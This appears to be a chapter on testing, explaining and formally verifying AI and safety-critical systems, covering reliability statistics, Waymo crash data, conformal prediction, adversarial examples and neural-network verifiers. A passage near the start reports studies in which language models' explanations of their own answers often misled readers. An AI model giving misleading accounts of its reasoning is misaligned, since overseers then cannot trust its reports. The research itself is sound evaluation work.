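People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But seeing the weights did not make them follow the model more closely when its predictions were good, and it made them worse at correcting its big mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. People who saw only the prediction moved further away from it than those who also saw the weights. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In a later experiment, pointing out the unusual feature largely removed the difference.

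Predicting a model's output requires different knowledge from spotting its errors. If a model adds $300,000 for every bathroom, anyone who knows its weights can predict that a third bathroom will raise the estimated price by $300,000. But they need to know something about apartments to see that this is too much for a one-bedroom apartment.

Some kinds of explanation help people predict an opaque model's outputs more than others. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds by having people predict a model's outputs before and after seeing the explanations. LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour around one input, helped people make predictions on tabular data. A method that showed similar examples helped them predict how an output would change if the input did. People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate whether it had helped them.

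The same test works for language models. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often misled people in this way, and that convincing explanations were no better than unconvincing ones at helping people predict the models' answers.

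More recent models do better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them, including GPT-5.2, on 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. Predictors that saw a model's explanation of its original answer made 11–37% fewer errors in predicting its answer to the altered question. At the top of that range, a predictor that was right 80% of the time without explanations would be right about 87% of the time with them. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different, stronger model, which suggests that it contained information about how the model decides. However, 5–15% of the explanations were badly misleading, and the predictors were language models, so people might benefit less.

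Explanations of a network's internal workings can reveal failures that nobody has seen yet, such as the missing brackets that Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit. This is more useful than predicting the next apartment price, but it takes far more work.

### Surprises from explicit rules

Engineers can calculate what a model-based system will do, sometimes for many cases at once, as with the braking formula. Not all explicit rules allow such a shortcut. One rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 along the way. The rule is easy to follow, but nothing about it suggests that 26 and 27 will behave so differently.

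People can fail to predict a system's behavior even when the calculation is easy, because nobody thinks to do it. On its first flight in 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. The software converted a number related to that speed into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number exceeded that limit, so the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had already failed in the same way. The inquiry board concluded that a simulation using the new rocket's flight path would have exposed the fault on the ground.

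The engineers had overlooked a case, as people who test language models often do. But anyone could have read the limit of 32,767 in the program before launch, and afterwards the engineers could find the faulty conversion and correct it. When ECMWF's network forecast false rain, its developers had no faulty line of code to correct, so they had to retrain the network.

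## Guarantees that come from samples

Engineers can count how often a system fails without understanding how it works. If they test it on cases drawn at random from those it will handle, the count gives a statistical guarantee, which is as valid for a neural network as for a ten-line program or a surgeon.

A clean record is the easiest case to work out. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

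(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have failed at least once with at least 95% probability, so engineers who saw no failures can rule out such a rate with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a certain complication can tell patients that the risk is probably below 6%, but not that it is zero.

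### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want failures that would bring down an airliner to be so rare that none is likely in the working life of an aircraft type. That comes to about one failure in 10⁹ hours. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show a rate this low.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter target, a probability of 10⁻⁹ that the software fails during a ten-hour flight. Software that barely met this target would average 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

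Fixing the bugs found in testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli use data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the failure rate kept falling along the same curve, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs had been removed. But by then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

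Such testing is practical only if the system acts rarely and each test is quick. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so tests of that length would save little or no time.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

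The distance needed also depends on how much safer the cars are. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take five billion miles. The paper objects that RAND, the driving-technology company Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo all used the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters for very safe cars. For an 80% improvement, the bell-curve formula gives only about 78 million miles, but 275 million are needed even if there are no deaths.

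By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

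The figures for serious injuries imply that Waymo had about three crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. A fleet that averaged eight or more such crashes over this distance would have less than a 5% chance of having three or fewer, so chance can't explain the difference. A poor comparison could explain it, so the human figures matter as much as Waymo's. For crashes with any injury, Waymo assumes that human drivers don't report 32% of their crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

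The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers had to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that they put only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles in that group. They found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

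It isn't clear from the data whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says that it has too few miles to test this and doesn't publish a separate death rate. If there had been no deaths in 271 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was hit by another car. One death raises the limit to about 1.75, and Waymo would have needed 435 million miles to bring it down to the national rate. The national rate is also a poor comparison for taxis that drive mainly in cities.

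Still, a car with 95% fewer serious crashes probably also has fewer fatal ones, since the two share many causes. Waymo adds that in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence depends on assumptions about how serious crashes relate to fatal ones and how simulations relate to real roads, so it isn't a statistical guarantee.

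The results cover city streets in places with almost no snow. They provide little evidence about motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles and paused its service in May 2026 because of problems at construction sites. They don't cover other companies' cars, because those companies don't have to publish their mileage. Waymo also pools the results from all its software versions. If the newest version had driven 20 million miles without a death, those miles alone would only rule out a rate above 15 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo relies on separate checks before each release to justify treating the new version like the old ones.

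### What Bloomfield and Rushby would add to testing

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. They expect the public to demand that driverless cars be much safer than human drivers. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. Showing that driverless cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, about a hundred times Waymo's total mileage.

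Beyond the number of tests, they argue that even for a target of one failure in a thousand, testers have to know how people will use the system, draw cases at random from that use, reproduce the conditions it will run in and judge every result correctly. Testers also have to assume that the future will be like the past. A program that slowly fills its memory could pass any number of one-day tests and fail after a month, and testers would know to run it for longer only if they had looked at how it stores data.

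Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a record of n hours without failure, taken alone, gives only about an even chance of another n. The chance is much better if engineers have also examined the design and are, say, 95% sure it has no faults. In the remaining 5% of cases, the system has some unknown failure rate. A high rate would probably have caused a failure during those n hours, and a very low one probably won't cause a failure soon. Even at the most dangerous rate in between, the chance of a failure is about 1.3% in the next n hours and about 3.6% in the next 10n. This reasoning, which assumes the worst about whatever the engineers don't know, is called conservative Bayesian inference.

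It makes very demanding targets practical, because engineers don't need to establish a billion safe hours before the first flight. A new system may run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, and 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies can complete in six weeks, are enough to support that. A first year without failures then supports a longer second year with more copies, and the process repeats. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised this procedure, known as *bootstrapping*, when it rests on tests and experience alone. He accepts it when engineers have good prior reasons for confidence, but notes that the first users still run a greater risk than later ones.

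However, most of the confidence comes from examining the design. An engineer who is 95% sure that the system has no faults already puts the chance of a failure at 5% or less before any testing, and the test lowers it only to 3.6% for the next 10n hours. The 95% is also a judgement, which the engineer has to defend by showing how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently do this for a neural network, so they prefer to put simpler, verifiable components around it.

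### Bounds on what a network has learned

Testers use cases that the developers kept out of training. *Generalisation bounds* limit a system's error on new cases using only its error on the training data. This is harder because training picks a function for how well it fits those data. If a million people each guess the results of 20 coin tosses, about one of them will get all 20 right by luck, and an organiser who picks the best guesser will be no better at predicting the next toss.

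A bound allows for this by counting the functions that the procedure could have picked. For any one function, the chance that its error on n random examples understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With M functions, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

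For a million functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.029. If the chosen function gets 5% of its training examples wrong, then with 95% confidence it will get at most 7.9% of new ones wrong. The bound holds no matter how the procedure chose the function, and using a million times as many functions would raise the square root only to 0.039.

The same formula is useless for an ordinary network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions. With 50,000 training examples, the formula limits the error only to about 1,490%. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous* because no error rate can exceed 100%.

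Better ways of counting functions can't fully solve this problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on 50,000 pictures with random labels from ten categories, and the networks learned every label. Such a network can be right only 10% of the time on new pictures. A bound that covers every function these networks can represent must therefore allow for a perfect training score and a 90% error rate on new pictures, even though the same networks do well when trained on real labels. To get a useful bound, theorists have to use some fact about the particular function that training produced.

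The most successful approach for language models relies on compression. If a program can describe a trained model in K bits, K × ln 2 can replace ln M, so more compressible models get tighter bounds. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a model the size of GPT-2 Small. Its best bound guaranteed roughly that the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of at least 1 in 4,000. Random guessing would give it 1 in 50,000, so the bound isn't vacuous, but even a poor language model does far better than 1 in 4,000.

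That work counted each document as one example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues found a way to count each token, although the tokens in a text depend on one another. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, with its 70 billion parameters. A rough calculation shows why counting tokens helps. At two bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 140 billion bits. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the square root comes to 0.19. If the compressed model's first choice for the next token is wrong for 55% of the training tokens, adding 0.19 gives a bound of 74%.

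The result of 0.19 depends only on the number of tokens per parameter, so it would be the same for a model ten times as large with ten times as much text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) improves on this by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. Larger models have tighter bounds because their losses vary less and compression degrades them less.

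These are real achievements, but the token-based bounds guarantee less than they seem to. They apply to the compressed model, and they cover other words that might have followed the passages in the training text, not new passages. They also limit the average prediction error, not how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A developer who only wants a guarantee does better with held-out data. Training didn't use the test cases to choose the function, so M is 1, and 10,000 test cases give a margin of 1.2 percentage points for a network of any size. The bounds are more valuable as a partial explanation of why large networks work on new data.

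### Conformal prediction step by step

An error rate describes a system's answers in general, but someone looking at one picture would rather know which answers are plausible for that picture. *Conformal prediction*, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can use any predictor to produce a set of plausible answers. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*.

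Take a network that sorts pictures of vehicles into ten types and gives each type a probability. For coverage of 90%, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 pictures that the network didn't train on and whose correct labels are known. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each picture a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
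3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. Say it is 0.8.
4. For a new picture, list every label that would score 0.8 or less, which means every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2.

If the network gives a new picture 70% for lorry, 25% for bus and 5% for van, the answer set is lorry and bus.

For the proof, suppose someone scores the new picture by its correct label and ranks it among the other 99. If all 100 pictures come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. The answer set contains the correct label exactly when the new picture ranks in the first 90, so the probability is 90%. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works or whether its probabilities are accurate.

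The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration pictures. An engineer who happens to collect 99 easy ones will set the threshold too low. The coverage an engineer actually gets is typically within three percentage points of 90% with 99 pictures, and within 0.3 points with 9,999.

A weaker predictor keeps the same coverage but gives larger sets. If a poor network often gives the correct label a low probability, the 90th score might be 0.95, so the engineer has to list every label with a probability of 5% or more. For a lorry in fog, the set might be lorry, bus, van, tram and tractor. If we replace the network with a random number generator that gives each label a score between 0 and 1, the threshold will be about 0.9, so the average set will contain nine of the ten labels. These sets will include the right label 90% of the time, but the driver will learn almost nothing from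 them.

Guaranteed coverage therefore measures how often the answer set contains the right answer, not how good the predictor is. Only a better predictor can make the sets small enough to act on, so a company that advertises 90% coverage should also publish the size of its answer sets.

### Failures that an average hides

In the example, 90% of the pictures might show vehicles by day and 10% by night. If the sets contain the right label for 95% of the day pictures and 45% of the night pictures, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right label for most of the night pictures.

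An engineer who suspects this can calibrate the system separately for night pictures. The same proof then gives 90% coverage at night, probably with larger sets. This works for any group someone has thought of, as long as it has enough calibration cases, which for 90% coverage means at least nine. With eight, the procedure needs a ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label. Dividing the pictures by night, rain, motorbikes and 50 cities would leave many combinations with fewer than nine pictures.

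It would be better to have 90% coverage for each individual picture, but no method can guarantee that without further assumptions. Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman proved this for systems that predict a number, such as the distance to a lorry. If exact inputs practically never repeat, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for each input, whatever the source of the data, must give intervals of infinite average length. This is because the sample contains no other case exactly like the new one, so it can't rule out any distance for that case.

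Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, including groups nobody has named. A crude way to do this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the failures, 1% of cases, fell in one group that makes up 10%, that group would still have 90% coverage. Covering 99% of cases requires much larger sets, but they proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can do substantially better.

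Engineers get around the theorem by assuming, for example, that a system makes similar errors on similar pictures. Its result on a picture of a lorry at dusk then provides some evidence about how it will do on a lorry at night. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, and no sample can show that the decision is correct for cases outside the sample.

### What justifies relying on the sample

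Distribution shift weakens all these guarantees. In winter, for example, night pictures might rise from 10% to 50% of the total. The system that covered 95% of day pictures and 45% of night pictures would then fall from 90% overall coverage to 70%. If no event's probability changes by more than d, coverage can't fall by more than d. Here d is 40 percentage points, so this bound guarantees only 50% coverage.

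*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how an engineer who knows what changed can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration cases. Night pictures are now five times as common, so each gets a weight of five, and each day picture gets a weight of about 0.56. The correction is valid only if night pictures look the same as before and the correct label for a given picture hasn't changed. These are assumptions about lighting and vehicles, and the engineer needs reasons from outside the sample to believe them.

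Explicit knowledge can also let one test cover many cases. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used what is known about braking and acceleration to calculate the most critical situations in which a car could still act safely. A car that passes such a test should also cope with easier cases. For example, the braking formula implies that a car that can stop within 35 m at 20 m/s can also do so at 15 m/s. The tests exposed major defects in four open-source autopilots, including accidents that random simulation would have been unlikely to find. Most of the accidents happened because the autopilot overestimated what the car could do when it switched from approaching a junction cautiously to crossing it.

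The inference from hard cases to easy ones also holds only if the autopilot makes its decisions in a regular way. Sifakis has warned that a learned autopilot may not, so its testers would have to go back to sampling easy cases as well as hard ones.

In a model-based system, the assumptions are usually written down, like the deceleration in the braking proof, so people can check them. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) observes that a learned system's assumptions are implicit in its structure and training data. Fine-tuning a network changes its parameters, so it invalidates earlier tests, even if the aim was to improve something unrelated. The paper recommends continuous monitoring, with software that compares the data a car receives on the road with the training data.

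Such a monitor could detect the first snow in a city whose training images contained none. It helps much less when the images stay the same but the correct response changes. If a city bans right turns at red lights without putting up signs, its junctions still look as they did in the training data, and the car will keep turning right on red until someone who knows about the new law changes the system.

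## Proving what a neural network will do

Unlike a statistical guarantee, which depends on how well the sample matches future cases, a proof about the network itself needs no sample. Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, so people can in principle prove what it outputs for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tested. They can do this without understanding why the formula works, but they have to handle its size and decide what to prove.

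### Adversarial examples and robustness

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence and changed each colour value by less than 1% of its range. The two pictures look the same to people, but the network labelled the new one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Pictures altered like this are called *adversarial examples*.

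Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect because they add up over many values. Take a simplified classifier that multiplies each of 3,072 colour values by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. If every value moves randomly up or down by 8/255, about 3% of its range, most of the effects cancel and the total typically changes by about 0.09. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the values with positive weights and lower the others, which changes the total by 4.8. Random testing would almost never find this combination of changes. For a real network, attackers calculate how the output responds to each value, change the values slightly in the most damaging direction, and repeat.

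A network is *robust* at a picture x if it gives the same label to every picture x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

If each value in a picture can change by up to ε = 8/255, it can take up to 17 levels, so a picture with 3,072 values has up to 10³⁷⁸⁰ neighbours, too many to test. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because a better attack might succeed.

### Bounding a small network by hand

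Most networks that researchers verify are built from *ReLUs*, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Here is a network with one input x and two ReLUs:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = a − b

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1 and we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates lower and upper bounds for each value in the network in turn. Since x lies between 0 and 1, so does a. The expression 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. The bounds on y are then 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, which don't prove the claim.

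These bounds are loose because they combine values that can't occur together. For y to reach 1, a would have to be 1 while b was 0. But a is 1 only when x is 1, and then b is 1 too. The method ignores that a and b depend on the same input. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before, so the error grows.

A better method keeps x in the calculation. Because x is never negative, a equals x. The graph of b starts at 0, ends at 1 and never rises above the straight line between those points, so b lies between 0 and x. Therefore y lies between x − x = 0 and x − 0 = x, which is at most 1. The lower bound is now exact, but the upper bound hasn't improved.

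Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this and proves that y never exceeds ½. If x is at most ½, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most ½. If x is at least ½, the second ReLU outputs b = 2x − 1, so y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is also at most ½.

| Method | Proved range of y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 |
| Straight-line bounds | 0 to 1 |
| Straight-line bounds, two cases | 0 to ½ (exact) |

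The strongest verifiers do this on a large scale, using *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds, split on one ReLU if the bounds don't settle the question, and drop each case as soon as its bounds settle it. α,β-CROWN, which has won the annual competition for such tools, also adjusts the straight lines. In the example, b is never below x − ½, so y is at most x − (x − ½) = ½, and no split is needed. Speed also depends on which ReLU the verifier splits on. Davis (2026) found that looking ahead at the effect of each possible split made two verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, consistently faster.

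### Why the problem is decidable but hard

No procedure can decide every question about every computer program, because programs can contain loops that may never end. A feed-forward ReLU network has no loops. Each of its n ReLUs either passes its input on or outputs zero, which gives at most 2ⁿ combinations. Within each combination the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its highest and lowest values. Checking every combination will therefore eventually produce the right answer, but a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, which is too many to check.

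Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether some input violates a property of such a network is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds a solution in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and solving it means choosing true (1) or false (0) for each variable so that every clause holds. ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true, so a network can add up one such term per clause, and the sum is 0 only if every clause holds. But the network also accepts fractions as inputs, and these could make the sum 0 without solving the puzzle. Applying the small network from the hand calculation to each input rules them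 out, because its output, x − ReLU(2x − 1), is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could quickly tell whether the sum and all these outputs can be 0 at once would quickly solve every puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of 100 networks built from puzzles in much this way. The answers are known in advance, so the networks can be used to check verifiers for bugs.

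NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that programs for solving logic puzzles routinely handle millions of variables, because puzzles that arise in practice are rarely the hardest ones. The theorem is good reason to expect that some networks will be too hard for any verifier, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular network will be.

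### The ACAS Xu aircraft networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers wrote an explicit model of how two aircraft move, with probabilities for movements nobody can foresee. They assigned a very high cost to a near-collision and a small one to an unnecessary turn. A computer then worked backwards from the end of each encounter, using the rule

cost of a piece of advice = its immediate cost + the average cost of following the best advice from then on

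It stored the results in a table. In each situation, the system gives the lowest-cost of five pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The table took up more than two gigabytes, and certified aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft would be at the same height. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs for the distance between the aircraft, their relative directions and their speeds.

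The networks also give advice for situations between the table's entries, for which nobody had calculated the right answer. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every point in a continuous range. Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties they had written. One requires the network to advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another forbids it from advising "no turn" if an aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer.

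Reluplex proved most of the properties, found inputs that violated two and ran out of time on one. One of the violated properties covers aircraft that are far apart in height when the previous advice was a weak left turn. The network should have repeated that advice or cleared the aircraft to fly on, but for some inputs it did neither. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the original checks took from seconds to days. The competition now uses them as a standard test and allows 116 seconds for each.

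Proving all ten properties would not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move in between. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible situations into small cells, bounded the network's output in each cell and calculated every situation the aircraft could reach next. They proved that networks modelled on the ACAS X family were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. With looser limits, they could no longer rule out collisions, although changes to the networks could restore the proof.

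Bak and Tran (2022) then checked the 45 original networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They worked backwards from collisions to find out whether any safe starting point could lead to one. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that only flies straight, they found collisions. The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered only single pieces of advice.

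An explicit model alone doesn't prevent such mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out mathematically which climbs and descents are safe. They found cases where a related system's table gave advice that conflicted with their theorem.

### Certificates for a whole control loop

Following every possible path becomes impractical over long periods. A *certificate* removes the need to do so. It is a function V of the system's state such that every state where V ≤ 0 is safe, and the controller never takes the system from such a state to one where V > 0. A system that starts with V ≤ 0 therefore stays safe forever.

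The braking formula gives a simple example. For a car that is already braking, let V = v²/(2a) − d, its stopping distance minus its gap to the lorry. If V ≤ 0, the gap can't be negative, so the car hasn't hit the lorry. As the car brakes, both distances shrink at v metres per second, so V never rises.

When nobody can write down such a function, researchers train a second network to serve as V and use a verifier to check both properties. The 2026 competition included problems of this kind, for control tasks with states of two to six numbers. Another set of problems involved proving that a network keeps a simulated drone stable. The problem designers had replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them, because ReLUs are easier to verify. Any proof therefore applies to the imitation, and someone still has to show how far the imitation departs from the equations.

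### What verifiers could do in 2026

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Stability |
| Each ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | Properties of the advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness on small pictures |
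| Classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness on small pictures |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one or more pixels |

The 94% figure isn't a success rate for networks in general, because almost a third of the problems came from one set, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, and only 18 concerned VGG-16. The size of the input range matters as much as the size of the network. If only one pixel of a picture can change, most ReLUs in even a huge network stay on or stay off, and few need splitting. Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions. The ones in the competition have two or three layers.

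Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported result from α,β-CROWN, 58 from another tool and 94 from the one that came fourth. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports a proof usually provides nothing that a second program could check. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually. Most proofs also treat numbers as exact, although computers round them, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another.

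The tool in second place, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. AI can evidently write a verifier about as good as the best that specialists have built over years, at least when it can draw on their published methods.

### What provable robustness costs in accuracy

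*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change of up to ε alters the label. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, is the usual benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen used some of the best available methods to train networks for it, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures:

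| Largest change (ε) and network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255, wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255, standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255, wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 95% of these pictures correctly. Training for provable robustness lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points at the smaller ε and nearly forty at the larger one, even when correct labels count without a proof. This is partly because the training method rewards tight interval bounds as well as correct labels on attacked pictures, and a network that has to keep its bounds tight can't fit the pictures as closely.

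Certified accuracy is lower than ordinary accuracy because the verifier finds counterexamples for some pictures and runs out of time on others. For the standard network at 2/255, the gap is 17.5 points, with 10.9 from counterexamples and 6.6 from timeouts. The wide network has almost the same share of counterexamples, 10.8 points, so its lower certified accuracy comes entirely from timeouts. With enough computing time, it might turn out to be the more robust of the two. At 8/255, faster verifiers would hardly help, because the networks mislabel altered versions of about a fifth of all pictures.

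*Randomised smoothing* needs less computation and gives a statistical certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label, which a small change to the picture can't easily alter. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) certified 71% accuracy this way on ImageNet, whose pictures are much larger and fall into 1,000 categories. It could use a large existing classifier because the method needs only the classifier's outputs. However, it limited the total size of the change, not the change to each value. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the permitted change is about a third of one brightness level per value.

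### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Engineers could state the ACAS Xu properties as formulas because those networks receive distances, directions and speeds. A camera network receives colour values, and nobody can write a formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) say in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that it is hard, and for some tasks perhaps impossible, to specify what a learned component should do.

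Robustness avoids this problem by relying on a person's judgement. Someone labels a photograph "pedestrian", and the specification requires the network to give the same label to every picture within ε of it. The proof doesn't cover pictures further away, and moving the pedestrian one pixel to the left changes many colour values along the outline by much more than 8/255. One set of competition problems allows for a moving camera by calculating each new view from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by only about a four-thousandth of a degree.

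Some verification problems involve small networks that recognise, for example, when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers generate paraphrases of a question, find the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and use a verifier to try to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model itself or any paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

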